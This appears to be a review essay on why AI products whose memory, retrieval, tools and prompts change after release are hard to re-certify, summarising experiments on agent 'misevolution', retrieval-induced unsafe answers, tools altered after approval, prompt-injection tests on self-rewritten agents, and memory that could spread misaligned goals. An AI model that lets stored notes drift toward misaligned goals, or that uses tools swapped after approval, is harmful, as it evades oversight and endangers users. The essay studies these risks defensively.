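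Testers may not be able to write realistic memories before release. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains why. Suppose a system occasionally writes a note that makes later copies of it more inclined to pursue some goal. Notes that lead later copies to keep and repeat them will become more common, so after months of use the memory might consistently promote a goal that was rare at release. Testers could produce a synthetic memory of the same size, but they couldn't reproduce the long chain of writing, reading and keeping that selected the entries, because the deployment is much larger than any audit.

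Redwood calls this risk speculative and knows of no clear real example. It also counts regular retraining on recent events as a possible form of long-term memory, so the argument applies to some weight updates too.

None of these authors ranks memory, retrieval and tools as harder to re-certify than weights. Qian and colleagues come closest, because they treat each user's stored state as part of the system under test and weight updates as optional. Redwood says that researchers have neglected memory compared with training, but not that memory is harder to re-certify. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, document failures in four parts of an agent without ranking them. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey 683 papers and find memory comparatively visible and weights harder to read, which favours the opposite ranking.

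### Four routes to "misevolution"

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean harm that arises when an agent changes itself through ordinary use, without an attacker or anyone choosing harmful training data. They tested four ways this can happen.

The first was the model itself. Every tested model that had trained on tasks it generated for itself had become less safe on standard tests. In a 200-step training run with a safety test every ten steps, the decline was gradual. A computer-use agent that had trained on its own failures began carrying out harmful instructions it used to refuse and no longer avoided phishing sites.

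In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With these strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, although its weights had not changed. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The tool experiments covered tools that agents write and tools that they download. In 25 cases, an agent first received a harmless request, such as unpacking an archive, and could write a tool for it. It then received a similar request for which a flawed tool would be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second request unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. To test downloads, the researchers created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies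 of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked six models to package them as tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the samples.

The last route was the workflow, which is part of the harness. An automated search ran for 20 rounds to improve a coding workflow and ended with one that makes three independent attempts and selects the best. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing about the workflow looks dangerous. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful one.

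Shao and colleagues also tried a simple mitigation for each route.

| Route and measure | Before | After the change | With mitigation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe answers, one 7-billion-parameter model | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% | Extra safety training |
| Memory: refusals of harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules |
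| Downloaded tools: refusals, Qwen3-235B | No equivalent | 7.3% | 69.0% | An instruction to check that a project is safe |
| Workflow: refusals of harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | A safety instruction in the selection step |

The rows use different models and tests, so they can't show which layer is most dangerous. An instruction that seems to address the cause may still fix little of the problem. The memory instruction recovered 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost. Shao and colleagues recommend automatic security scans for tools that agents write themselves, but they did not test the scans.

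A second memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Without the history, all seven models responded safely every time. With it, they gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average, and in 51.4% when told to treat memories only as references. In one case, an agent whose past reassurances had been rated highly told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary use produces misleading memories.

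They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent built its own memory, and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent was stable until round 50 but much less safe by round 60. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. This is one simulated run with very few test queries. Still, the self-trained model's results showed a downward trend, whereas the customer-service agent's earlier results showed no sign of the coming drop.

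### The same tests on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the 40-case design on eleven newer models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report that Shao co-wrote. In customer service, ten of the eleven models were unsafe in at most 10% of cases without a memory and in at least 90% with one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100%. In sales, however, those ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without a memory, so memory explains only part of the sales results.

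The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never unsafe in any of the four domains, with or without a memory. So a misleading memory doesn't cause the failure in every model, though 40 cases are too few to rule out rarer failures.

Instructions again helped unevenly. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in sales fell from 100% to zero but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two models' unsafe rates in sales rose by 20 percentage points. The average rate in customer service across all eleven models fell only from 89% to 80%.

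In the tool tests, agents that reused their own tools caused an unsafe outcome in 24% to 56% of cases, and they accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. A safety reminder cut acceptance from 86% to 3% for Claude and from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2. Even with the reminder, Claude reused unsafe tools 40% of the time. A model that resists bad memories can evidently remain vulnerable to bad tools, so a developer can't infer resistance to one from resistance to the other.

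Liu and colleagues also found a case where self-modification did no harm. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an agent could rewrite the "SOUL" file that holds its standing instructions. They then gave one rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often with all four models, though for two of them the difference was a single attack. For Qwen3-32B, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents learned caution from the forum, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety.

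The agents had also stored what they learned in logs, new text files, skill files and Python code. The researchers tested only the SOUL files because results from the other formats were hard to reproduce. An auditor would have the same problem when deciding whether an agent that has rewritten itself in six places is still safe.

### How harmless content gains authority

Harmful content is easier to look for than harmless content in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues argue that legitimate information can become unsafe when a system reuses it with more persistence, wider scope or more authority than it originally had. They trace the example sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more."

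Suppose a travel assistant reads on a web page that the fastest option is best. This is an untrusted claim, and the assistant can ignore it. If the assistant summarises the page and saves the claim as a preference, it will return in later sessions, perhaps with no record that it came from a website rather than the user. An offline job that turns stored preferences into procedures may then make it a workflow rule to pick the fastest option. The rule can now affect many tasks, and the assistant spends money when it uses the rule to fill in a booking, even though the wording has hardly changed since the web page.

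As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose separating permission to store something from permission to act on it, which they call activation authority. Approval to save the sentence as a note would not allow the system to use it to choose a flight. Each time the sentence moved to a more powerful role, the system would have to check that the new use was authorised, that the sentence's source and scope were still attached to it, and that nobody had discarded evidence against it.

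The refund failure fits this account. One customer's high rating was a true record of one event, and the agent turned it into a rule for every customer. A filter that searched memory for false or malicious statements would have found nothing to remove.

### Changes to what a system retrieves

A retrieval system can change because someone adds documents, rebuilds the index or replaces the embedding model. These changes have very different effects.

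In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 passages, then ran them again after adding about 1,980 more. On average, 80% of each query's top 50 passages remained, in the same order. This is about what one would expect if the new passages were as relevant as the old ones, since the old ones made up 80% of the larger index. The figure ranged from 64% to 92% across queries, so the average can hide a larger change in one topic.

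Rebuilding an index can change search results even when the documents stay the same. Many indexes save time by searching only part of the collection, and some divide it partly at random. Wang, Tallent and colleagues found that common search methods can give identical results on every run when the operator controls the settings and random seeds. A company can therefore eliminate most of this drift by recording and reusing those settings and seeds.

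An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a search returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. When Wang, Tallent and colleagues compared three such models on the same 5,000 passages, any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results, and they ranked the shared passages quite differently. The three models came from different developers, so an upgrade within one model family might change the results less.

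Such an upgrade can't happen all at once, because the numbers from the old and new models don't match. In an extreme test in *Drift-Adapter* (2025), queries from a new model on an index built by a much simpler one scored 0.213, on a scale where a complete rebuild scores 1. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that every upgrade method must eventually reprocess every document. In one method, the old index supplies candidates and the new model ranks them, while the system also searches the documents it has already reprocessed. In one of the paper's tests, the system had reprocessed 26.4% of the collection by the time it had answered all the queries. A query's results can therefore depend on how far the upgrade has progressed, and a safety test run halfway through would describe a temporary mixture of the old and new systems.

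### Safety with and without retrieval

These retrieval studies measure which documents are retrieved, not whether the answers are safe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, measured safety by putting 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Eight models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers spread from seven risk categories to all 16.

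An and colleagues judged only 5.3% of the document sets retrieved from Wikipedia unsafe. Even when the documents were safe, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. The model sometimes misused harmless facts, for example by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading the police, and sometimes added harmful knowledge of its own that it would not have revealed without the documents. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, with 0.7% unsafe answers when the documents were safe.

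In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by asking five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions. A second model judged whether each answer contained the harmful information.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Related documents without it | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
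| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Random documents made every model safer, partly because the models responded that the documents didn't contain the answer. Long inputs are therefore not dangerous in themselves. Related documents without the answer had little effect on most models, which conflicts with what An and colleagues found. Qwen was the exception, and automated safety judges also flagged clearly more of its responses as harmful with these documents than with none. The results may differ partly because the teams defined safe documents differently. An and colleagues used two models to label documents as safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the document that contained the answer.

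The two studies agree that a safety score measured without retrieval does not carry over to a system with retrieval. Qwen ranked third of the five models for safety without documents and last with related documents. The number of changed documents is also a poor guide to the risk, because replacing all of them with gardening articles could make the system safer, while adding one article on explosives could make it less safe.

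### Tools that change after approval

When a tool's interface changes, calls in the old format often fail, which makes the change noticeable. Qian and colleagues cite a study of 998 bug reports from software for building agents, in which misuse of an interface accounted for 33% of failures and incompatible interfaces for another 22%. The problem is more serious when an assistant tries to repair a failed call using outdated memories and produces a request that runs but does the wrong thing.

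A tool can also change what it does while keeping the same interface. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 37,160 version changes in a public registry of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to AI assistants. The registry tracks each server's description, software package and address, but not its tool definitions. A company that monitors the registry can see when a description is reworded, but not when a tool starts working differently.

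*ProbeID* (2026) tested live tools by sending identical requests to 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from their original ones, although every server still reported the same version number. A different answer is not necessarily a fault. On day 69, for example, a tool that lists folders gave a different answer because something had changed on the researchers' own computer. But a company that approved those tools by version number would not have known to check them again.

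*ETDI* (2025) describes how a provider can wait until a user has approved a tool, then change what it does, which data it reads or which permissions it needs. Assistants typically record that the user approved a tool of that name, but don't fetch and check its full definition before each call. *ETDI* proposes explicit access rules and stronger proof of a tool's identity. These measures would catch an altered definition, but not the kind of drift that *ProbeID* found, in which nothing in the version record changes.

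Checking behaviour before use helps more with that. When *ProbeID* simulated tools that turned malicious after approval, such a check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that checking only the tools that have changed most in the past leaves too many outdated descriptions unchecked.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

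The clearest incident in these layers came in the spring of 2026, when users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three deliberate changes to the product around the model.

| Change | Began | Ended | Claude models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
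| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt line limiting the length of responses | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of the three was a change to the weights, and developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, which connects other software directly to the models, were not affected. The first two overlapped for twelve days, and each of the three affected a different part of the traffic. The result looked to Anthropic like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first the company could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

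The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company misjudged whether users would prefer better results or shorter waits.

The second began as a way to save computing costs. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning from the context once. Instead it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so the model worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

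The third change told the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop from the word limits. The drop also appeared with Opus 4.6, whose weights had not changed. Without that comparison, engineers could easily have blamed the new model, because Anthropic released the word limits on the same day as Opus 4.7.

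Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to Claude Code's system prompt, and releases riskier changes gradually. Companies have usually reserved these precautions for new weights.

The incident shows that a readable two-sentence change can pass weeks of testing and still do harm. It is weaker evidence about memory, because Anthropic made all three changes itself, knew when it made them and could reverse them for everyone. The harm it reported was also worse coding, not unsafe behaviour. If the same line had been in the memories of 10,000 users, each with different text around it, no engineer could have found it by editing one prompt.

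### Reading, filtering and deleting

Defenders of the opposite view reply that people can read, filter and delete text, but can't do this with parameters. Redwood agrees that readable memory is easier to audit. It also recommends periodically erasing memory, dividing it into separate stores, and having a copy of the model that can't access the memory check the system's actions. Developers can nearly always return the system to its initial state, although deleting an entry may not undo what it has already influenced.

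Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, set out a detailed design for filtering memory. One problem they want to prevent is drift through repeated summarising, in which "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food". They measure this drift as

δ = 1 − sim(*E*(*M*), *E*(*K*))

where *M* is the current memory, *K* is an accurate record, *E* turns each into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar the two lists are.

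Their design checks every new entry against a protected set of core facts and rejects it if the two contradict each other. When the agent looks something up, a second filter removes entries that the user may not see or that have become too old. An entry's freshness is

*w* = exp(−(*t*/η)<sup>κ</sup>)

where *t* is the time since its last successful use, and η and κ set how quickly it fades. If η is 30 days and κ is 1, an entry that nobody has used for 60 days scores 0.14. The system also keeps a permanent log of the original events and corrects the memory against it after every *N* updates. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the drift stays on the order of *N*ε instead of growing with the total number of updates. With 10,000 updates and a correction after every 100, that is a hundredfold reduction, provided that each correction really removes the accumulated error.

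Lam and colleagues have not tested the design, and they acknowledge that its checks would slow the agent down and might reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. The design would probably also have missed the refund rule, because the rule contradicted no core fact, its high rating would have matched the log, and frequent use would have kept the entry fresh.

Reading an entry has a similar limit, because its text does not show how strongly it will steer later decisions. Anyone could read Claude Code's word limits, but their negative effect appeared only when engineers removed them and reran the evaluations. Telling an agent that its memories are only references reduced their influence much less than the wording suggests. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which true personal memories made a model more willing to answer a harmful request, and in which individually harmless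 experiences became harmful together.

Testers can measure the influence of a prompt line or memory entry by removing it and testing again, but the number of tests grows quickly. A prompt with 20 lines needs 20 tests to remove each line once, and 190 more to remove every pair. A memory with 2,000 entries has almost two million pairs, and each user's memory has different entries.

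## The case that the interaction between layers is the hardest part

Some people doubt that any one layer is the hardest to oversee. A company could test its weights, memory, tools and prompts separately, find nothing wrong, and still release a system that fails, because each test kept the other layers fixed. OpenAI's sycophantic update was a similar case, though it involved a combination of training changes rather than layers.

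A change in one layer can alter how another behaves, as when new weights lead the model to read an old memory file differently. It can also alter how another layer updates. If a new prompt changes which answers users like, and a training pipeline learns from those reactions, the prompt has changed the next set of weights. The new weights will change users' reactions again, creating a feedback loop of the kind control engineers study.

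### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu (2026) express this view in equations in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They model an AI agent and the physical machine it controls as one dynamical system. The system's state includes the machine's state *x*, the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters θ, the strategy or tool it is using, the workflow that connects its components, and a description of its goal.

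They define agency as the authority to change the controller while it is running. An autopilot with a fixed control law can fly a plane without help, so it is autonomous, but it has no agency in this sense. Each of their five levels adds to the powers of the level below. The third column, which is not theirs, gives the closest match among the layers of an AI product.

| Level | What the agent can change while running | Closest layer | Kind of system |
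|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | None | Fixed |
| 2 | Its memory and parameters | Memory, adapters, core weights | Time-varying |
| 3 | Which ready-made tool or strategy it uses | Tools | Switched |
| 4 | How its components connect, such as by adding a planning step | Harness | Hybrid (continuous change plus jumps) |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of the controller | Prompts | Hybrid, with a design that also changes |

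A coding assistant that writes its own memory and chooses among tools is already at Level 3.

### How adaptation uses up the stability margin

Eslami and Yu's Theorem 1 covers an agent that adapts its parameters and also switches between strategies. Suppose that each strategy has a Lyapunov function that decays at a rate of at least γ when the parameters are frozen. This rate is the stability margin. When the parameters change, they do so at a speed of at most ρ, and *L* measures how strongly such a change can push the Lyapunov function up. The guaranteed rate of decay then falls to γ − *L*ρ. Each switch can multiply the function by at most ν. The machine's state converges to its target if γ is greater than *L*ρ and the average time between switches satisfies

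τ<sub>a</sub> > ln ν / (γ − *L*ρ)

Without adaptation, this is the ordinary average dwell-time condition. With γ = 1 and ν = 2, the required time grows as follows.

| Cost of adaptation, *L*ρ | Remaining margin | Minimum average time between switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.93 |

Suppose one engineer tests the switching with frozen parameters and approves an average of one switch per time unit. A second engineer tests adaptation without switching and approves an *L*ρ of 0.5. Both are right about what they tested, but when the system switches and adapts together, the theorem requires 1.39 time units between switches, so it no longer guarantees stability. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system might still be stable, though neither engineer has shown that it is.

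Delay reduces the margin in the same way. Eslami and Yu add up the delays from reasoning, tool calls and other decisions, and subtract a multiple of the total from γ. If a tool slows down, a previously acceptable rate of switching can therefore become unacceptable, even if the tool's answers are as good as before.

They also offer a way to enforce the minimum interval. The agent keeps a running score that favours one strategy when positive and the other when negative, but it switches only when the score passes zero by more than a threshold *h*. If the score can change by at most *M* per unit of time, switches are at least 2*h*/*M* apart. For example, if *h* is 0.2 and *M* is 0.05 per hour, switches are at least eight hours apart. An agent that always picks the strategy that currently looks best may switch too often while its parameters are still adapting.

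### A shared budget

Theorem 2 extends this to all five levels. Its condition is

γ > *L*<sub>θ</sub>ρ + *L*<sub>d</sub>η + βτ + ln ν<sub>σ</sub>/τ<sub>σ</sub> + ln ν<sub>c</sub>/τ<sub>c</sub>

The terms on the right measure how much stability is lost through adapting parameters, changing goals or designs, delay, switching strategies and rearranging the workflow. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget because every kind of change uses up part of the same margin. A team that wants to update parameters faster may have to switch strategies less often.

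They point out that when different agents control different terms, no agent can generally verify the condition alone. Companies that share responsibility for an AI product would have the same problem. The vendor decides how often to update the weights, a customer's administrator adds tools, and an outside provider determines how quickly those tools respond. Each might stay within a sensible limit without knowing how much of the margin the others had used.

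Eslami and Yu tested the theorems on a simulated system with only two variables, which switches between two linear rules. With γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2 and no adaptation or delay, Theorem 1 predicts stability if switches are more than 1.30 seconds apart on average. The main text puts the observed boundary at about 1.2 seconds, but a figure caption puts it at about 1.35. A boundary of 1.2 seconds is consistent with the theorem, which can require slower switching than necessary, but instability at 1.32 seconds would mean that the constants were wrong.

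Eslami and Yu estimated γ from the eigenvalues of the two rules, but their printed equation also has a delayed term, which still acts when the delay is zero. Including this term lowers one rule's slowest decay rate from 0.609 to about 0.10, and the formula would then require 7.7 seconds between switches. The close match between 1.30 and 1.2 is therefore only weak evidence that the theorem is accurate. The printed equation also omits θ, so it doesn't show how adaptation affects the state.

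Eslami and Yu then ran the system with adaptation, delay and switching together. In a stable run, these reduced the margin by 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, leaving 0.217. In an unstable run, the reductions were 2.8, 0.5 and 1.971. They exceeded the budget from the outset, before the state had visibly grown, and Eslami and Yu suggest using the budget as an early warning. But adaptation and switching each exceeded the whole margin in that run, so it doesn't show that changes can be acceptable separately and fail together, which is the claim at issue here. Reductions of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 would have made a better test.

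### Whether the theorems apply to language-model agents

To apply these theorems to a product such as a coding assistant, an engineer would need five things, starting with a known equilibrium. An aircraft controller has one, such as level flight at a set speed, but a coding assistant's memory and context have no natural equilibrium because they are supposed to keep changing as it works. Under Theorem 2, the agent's memory, parameters and goals all converge to the origin along with the machine's state, and a user would not want an assistant's memory to do that.

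A language model's prompt can affect whether its output settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it and measured how the meaning changed. The text settled into a stable range of meanings when the model was prompted to paraphrase it, but not when the same model was prompted to negate it. A tester who found an equilibrium under one prompt could therefore lose it by editing the prompt.

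The second requirement is a Lyapunov function, and nobody has one for such an agent. Proving that a function always falls requires equations for the system, or at least firm limits on how it can behave. Tacheny notes that the usual smoothness assumptions cannot be verified when a model turns text into text. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys work on language models in control systems and finds almost no Lyapunov analyses. Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as Lyapunov functions, but for much smaller systems. *A Novel Multi-Timescale Stability-Preserving Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Controller Framework for Adaptive Control* (Labbaf Khaniki, Taroodi and Safizadeh, 2025) tests this approach on a system with eight variables and a robot arm with five joints.

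Bounded update rates are easier to arrange. A company can limit how many memory entries an agent writes in a day, how far the weights move in one training step, and how often a new prompt goes out. This meets only part of the requirement, because a small edit can have a large effect. For example, adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning. The theorem accounts for this effect through *L*, which nobody knows how to measure for a prompt.

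The fast parts also have to be stable while the slow parts are held fixed. The memory of Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent had not settled even after 50 stable rounds. A company could come closer to meeting this requirement by regularly erasing the assistant's memory, but users would lose what it had learned about them.

Finally, someone has to measure the constants. Eslami and Yu concede that the bounds may be hard to verify for complex decision processes, such as those involving large language models, and leave the problem to future work. A company could estimate ν by changing models and seeing how much its test scores moved. But ν bounds the worst case across all possible states, which a sample of tests can miss.

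Du and Chan run into the same difficulty. They argue that if a control loop tolerates small disturbances and the language model's errors are bounded, the whole system should stay close to its target. They call this "a design template, not a theorem". No one yet knows a bound for the errors, partly because a model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

Language-model agents partly meet the requirement on update rates and do not meet the other four. The stability theorems therefore prove nothing about whether these agents are stable.

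The Markus–Yamabe system is a counterexample to the general rule that a changing system is stable whenever each of its snapshots is stable. Inferring from separate tests that a whole AI system is safe therefore requires a further reason, such as evidence that its layers hardly affect one another.

### Stable but unsafe

Even a valid proof of stability would not show that an agent is safe. Du and Chan treat stability and safety as separate properties, and define safety as the system never leaving a set of acceptable states. A customer-service agent that had settled into granting every refund request would be stable, because it would return to that behavior after any small disturbance.

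*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical picture of this. It considers the function

*V*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x*\*‖²

where *x*\* is a hypothetical "contaminated" equilibrium of the agent. If *V* kept falling, the agent would be moving towards the contaminated state, and small corrections would wear off. The same mathematics that reassures an aircraft engineer would then explain why a fault persists. The paper presents this as a heuristic, because researchers have no access to the true state of a deployed system or the rule by which it changes.

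Instability can also be harmless. An assistant that helps someone brainstorm is supposed to wander.

To prove safety in the engineers' sense, someone has to define the acceptable states precisely. That is possible for a rule such as "never run a command outside the project folder", which ordinary software can check. Nobody knows how to write "never give misleading medical advice" in a form that a proof could use.

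### Training prompts and weights together

Experiments on learning systems provide more direct evidence about coupling. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained two layers of a system together, a method they call Fast-Slow Training. The slow layer was the weights of a language model (Qwen3-8B in most experiments), which they updated by reinforcement learning. The fast layer was a set of four or eight prompts, which a second model revised after reading the first model's failures.

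Each cycle starts by fitting the prompts to the current weights. The prompts then stay fixed while the weights go through six training steps. The slow layer (the weights) therefore updates more often than the fast layer (the prompts). The prompts are called "fast" because revising them can change the model's behaviour quickly and with few resources.

Tiwari and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on the weights alone. On three main tasks (predicting the output of programs, solving mathematics problems and writing search queries for fact-checking), their method reached the other's best score in 1.4 to 3 times fewer steps. At the same score, its weights were also closer to those of the original model, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to each next token. The divergence was up to 70% lower, and 78% lower in a test with the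 larger Qwen3-32B. It was no lower in mathematics, probably because the starting model for that task was worse at following instructions.

This is encouraging if weights are the hardest layer to re-certify, because some of the learning moved out of the weights and into text that people can read. But the 70% describes only the weights. The prompts changed too, and one grew from four sentences to several hundred words, so the whole system may have moved further from the original than its weights did. The experiments also measured accuracy, not safety, and a low average divergence could hide a large change in the answers to a few dangerous requests.

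The two layers also came to depend on each other. On the program task, the original model scored 22.8% and ordinary reinforcement learning achieved 38.1%. The jointly trained weights scored 43.1% with their own prompt but only 25.1% without it. The new weights alone therefore added about 2 percentage points, and in a separate experiment a prompt optimised for the original model added about 7, but the jointly trained weights and prompt together added about 20. The evaluations differed slightly, but not by enough to explain the gap.

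On the fact-checking task, the jointly trained weights worked best with the prompt that had evolved alongside them. They scored 21.2% with that prompt, 17.9% with a prompt that Tiwari and colleagues had optimised for the original model, and 11.6% with the original prompt.

Prompts also become less effective as the weights change. When the team revised the prompts every 48 steps instead of every six, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.9% on the program task and from 22.9% to 20.4% on fact-checking. These losses are modest over a few hundred training steps, but a vendor that changes a model's weights cannot assume that an unchanged prompt works as well as before.

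### An overseer that acts late

Re-certification takes time, so an overseer often acts on information about a system that has since changed. A simple equation shows why this can cause trouble. Let *u* be the system's deviation from its target, and suppose the overseer corrects it at rate *b*, based on a measurement that is Δ time units old:

*du/dt* = −*b* *u*(*t* − Δ)

The deviation dies out only if the correction rate *b* times the delay Δ is less than π/2 (about 1.57). An overseer that corrects 10% a day can tolerate a delay of almost 16 days. One that corrects 50% a day can tolerate only about three days, because it keeps correcting after the deviation is gone and causes a new one in the opposite direction.

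In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) derives a limit of this kind for a population whose members gain from "radical" behaviour but risk punishment by a regulator. The limit is lower when the regulator responds more sharply. In Itkin's numerical example, it is 0.47 time units, and doubling the sharpness cuts it to about 0.25.

Itkin then simulated 240 simple agents on a network and ran each condition 50 times. Fixed agents ignored the regulator. Reactive agents became more radical as soon as the regulator's alarm was low. Learning agents used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each action has worked. The next table gives the share of runs that Itkin classed as "runaway", meaning more than 40% of agents were radical at some point in the second half of the run.

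| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" is a strong word for these results, because the radical share swung up and down and its average in the second half of a run never exceeded 30%. The figures also depend on the cut-off. With a delay of 20 steps, the rate for reactive agents is 100% if the cut-off is 30% and 64% if it is 50%, although the order of the three types stays the same.

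Itkin concludes that the danger comes from reacting immediately to outdated signals, and that learning partly protects against it because the agents remember past punishments. When the regulator also learned, runaway outcomes fell from 32% to 20%, though this drop could be due to chance, and milder oscillations rose from 32% to 40%.

The simulation involved no language models, and nobody can convert its steps into days of safety testing. Its most useful comparison is between the fixed agents and the others. A model with frozen weights doesn't respond to its evaluators, so a late evaluation leaves a fault in place for longer but can't set off this kind of oscillation. If a model keeps training on a reward, and its developer changes that reward to fix last month's behaviour after the behaviour has already changed, the correction could overshoot. The case for coupling as the main difficulty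 is therefore strongest for companies that continually retrain models on data from their own products.

### What remains useful

Control theory still suggests several precautions for AI products, but their justification is weaker there than in engineering.

| Precaution | Basis in control engineering | Basis for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how fast each layer changes | Theorem | Analogy, because nobody can calculate the limit |
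| Leave a minimum interval between changes | Theorem | Analogy for the length of the interval; engineering practice for finding the cause of a fault |
| Keep each layer within fixed bounds | Theorem, if everything inside the bounds is safe | Engineering practice |
| Re-test the fast layers after a slow layer changes | Theorem | Analogy, with some support from Fast-Slow Training |
| Use test inputs that exercise whatever may have drifted | Theorem, if the engineer's model has the right structure | Analogy and engineering practice |

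The second precaution, spacing changes out, would be worth taking even without the theorem, because it gives engineers time to see the effect of one change before the next arrives. Anthropic's engineers did not have that time when changes to Claude Code overlapped. The drawback is that an urgent safety fix may have to wait or break the rule.

The last precaution comes from persistent excitation. Nobody can exercise every combination of billions of parameters, but a developer can ask what recent changes might have affected. A company that has started to train on users' ratings should test for flattery, even if the model has never shown it before.

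Fixed bounds come closest to a real guarantee, provided that ordinary software enforces them. Du and Chan recommend having the language model propose goals and settings while a faster, certified controller keeps the machine stable. They also describe a "safety chip", an outside monitor that translates a user's safety rules into formal logic and vetoes any action that would break them. A coding assistant could have a similar monitor that blocks commands outside the project folder. Changes to the weights, the memory or the prompt would not affect how the monitor works, so it would not need to be approved again after them. A change to a tool might require new approval, because the monitor's rules depend on each command still doing what it did when the rules were written.

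## Whether undoing a change in one layer restores the earlier behaviour

When a change to an AI product causes a fault, the obvious repair is to undo it. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic removed the word limits from Claude Code's system prompt. If this works in each layer separately, the fast layers are fairly easy to govern, because a company can let prompts and memories change freely and reverse any changes that cause faults. That would support the view that weights are the hardest layer to govern. But a bad prompt may already have shaped what the agent stored in memory, and a bad memory may have entered training data. If those effects remain after the repair, a company has to know the history of every layer, and the case for coupling becomes stronger.

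### Tallam's two rollback experiments

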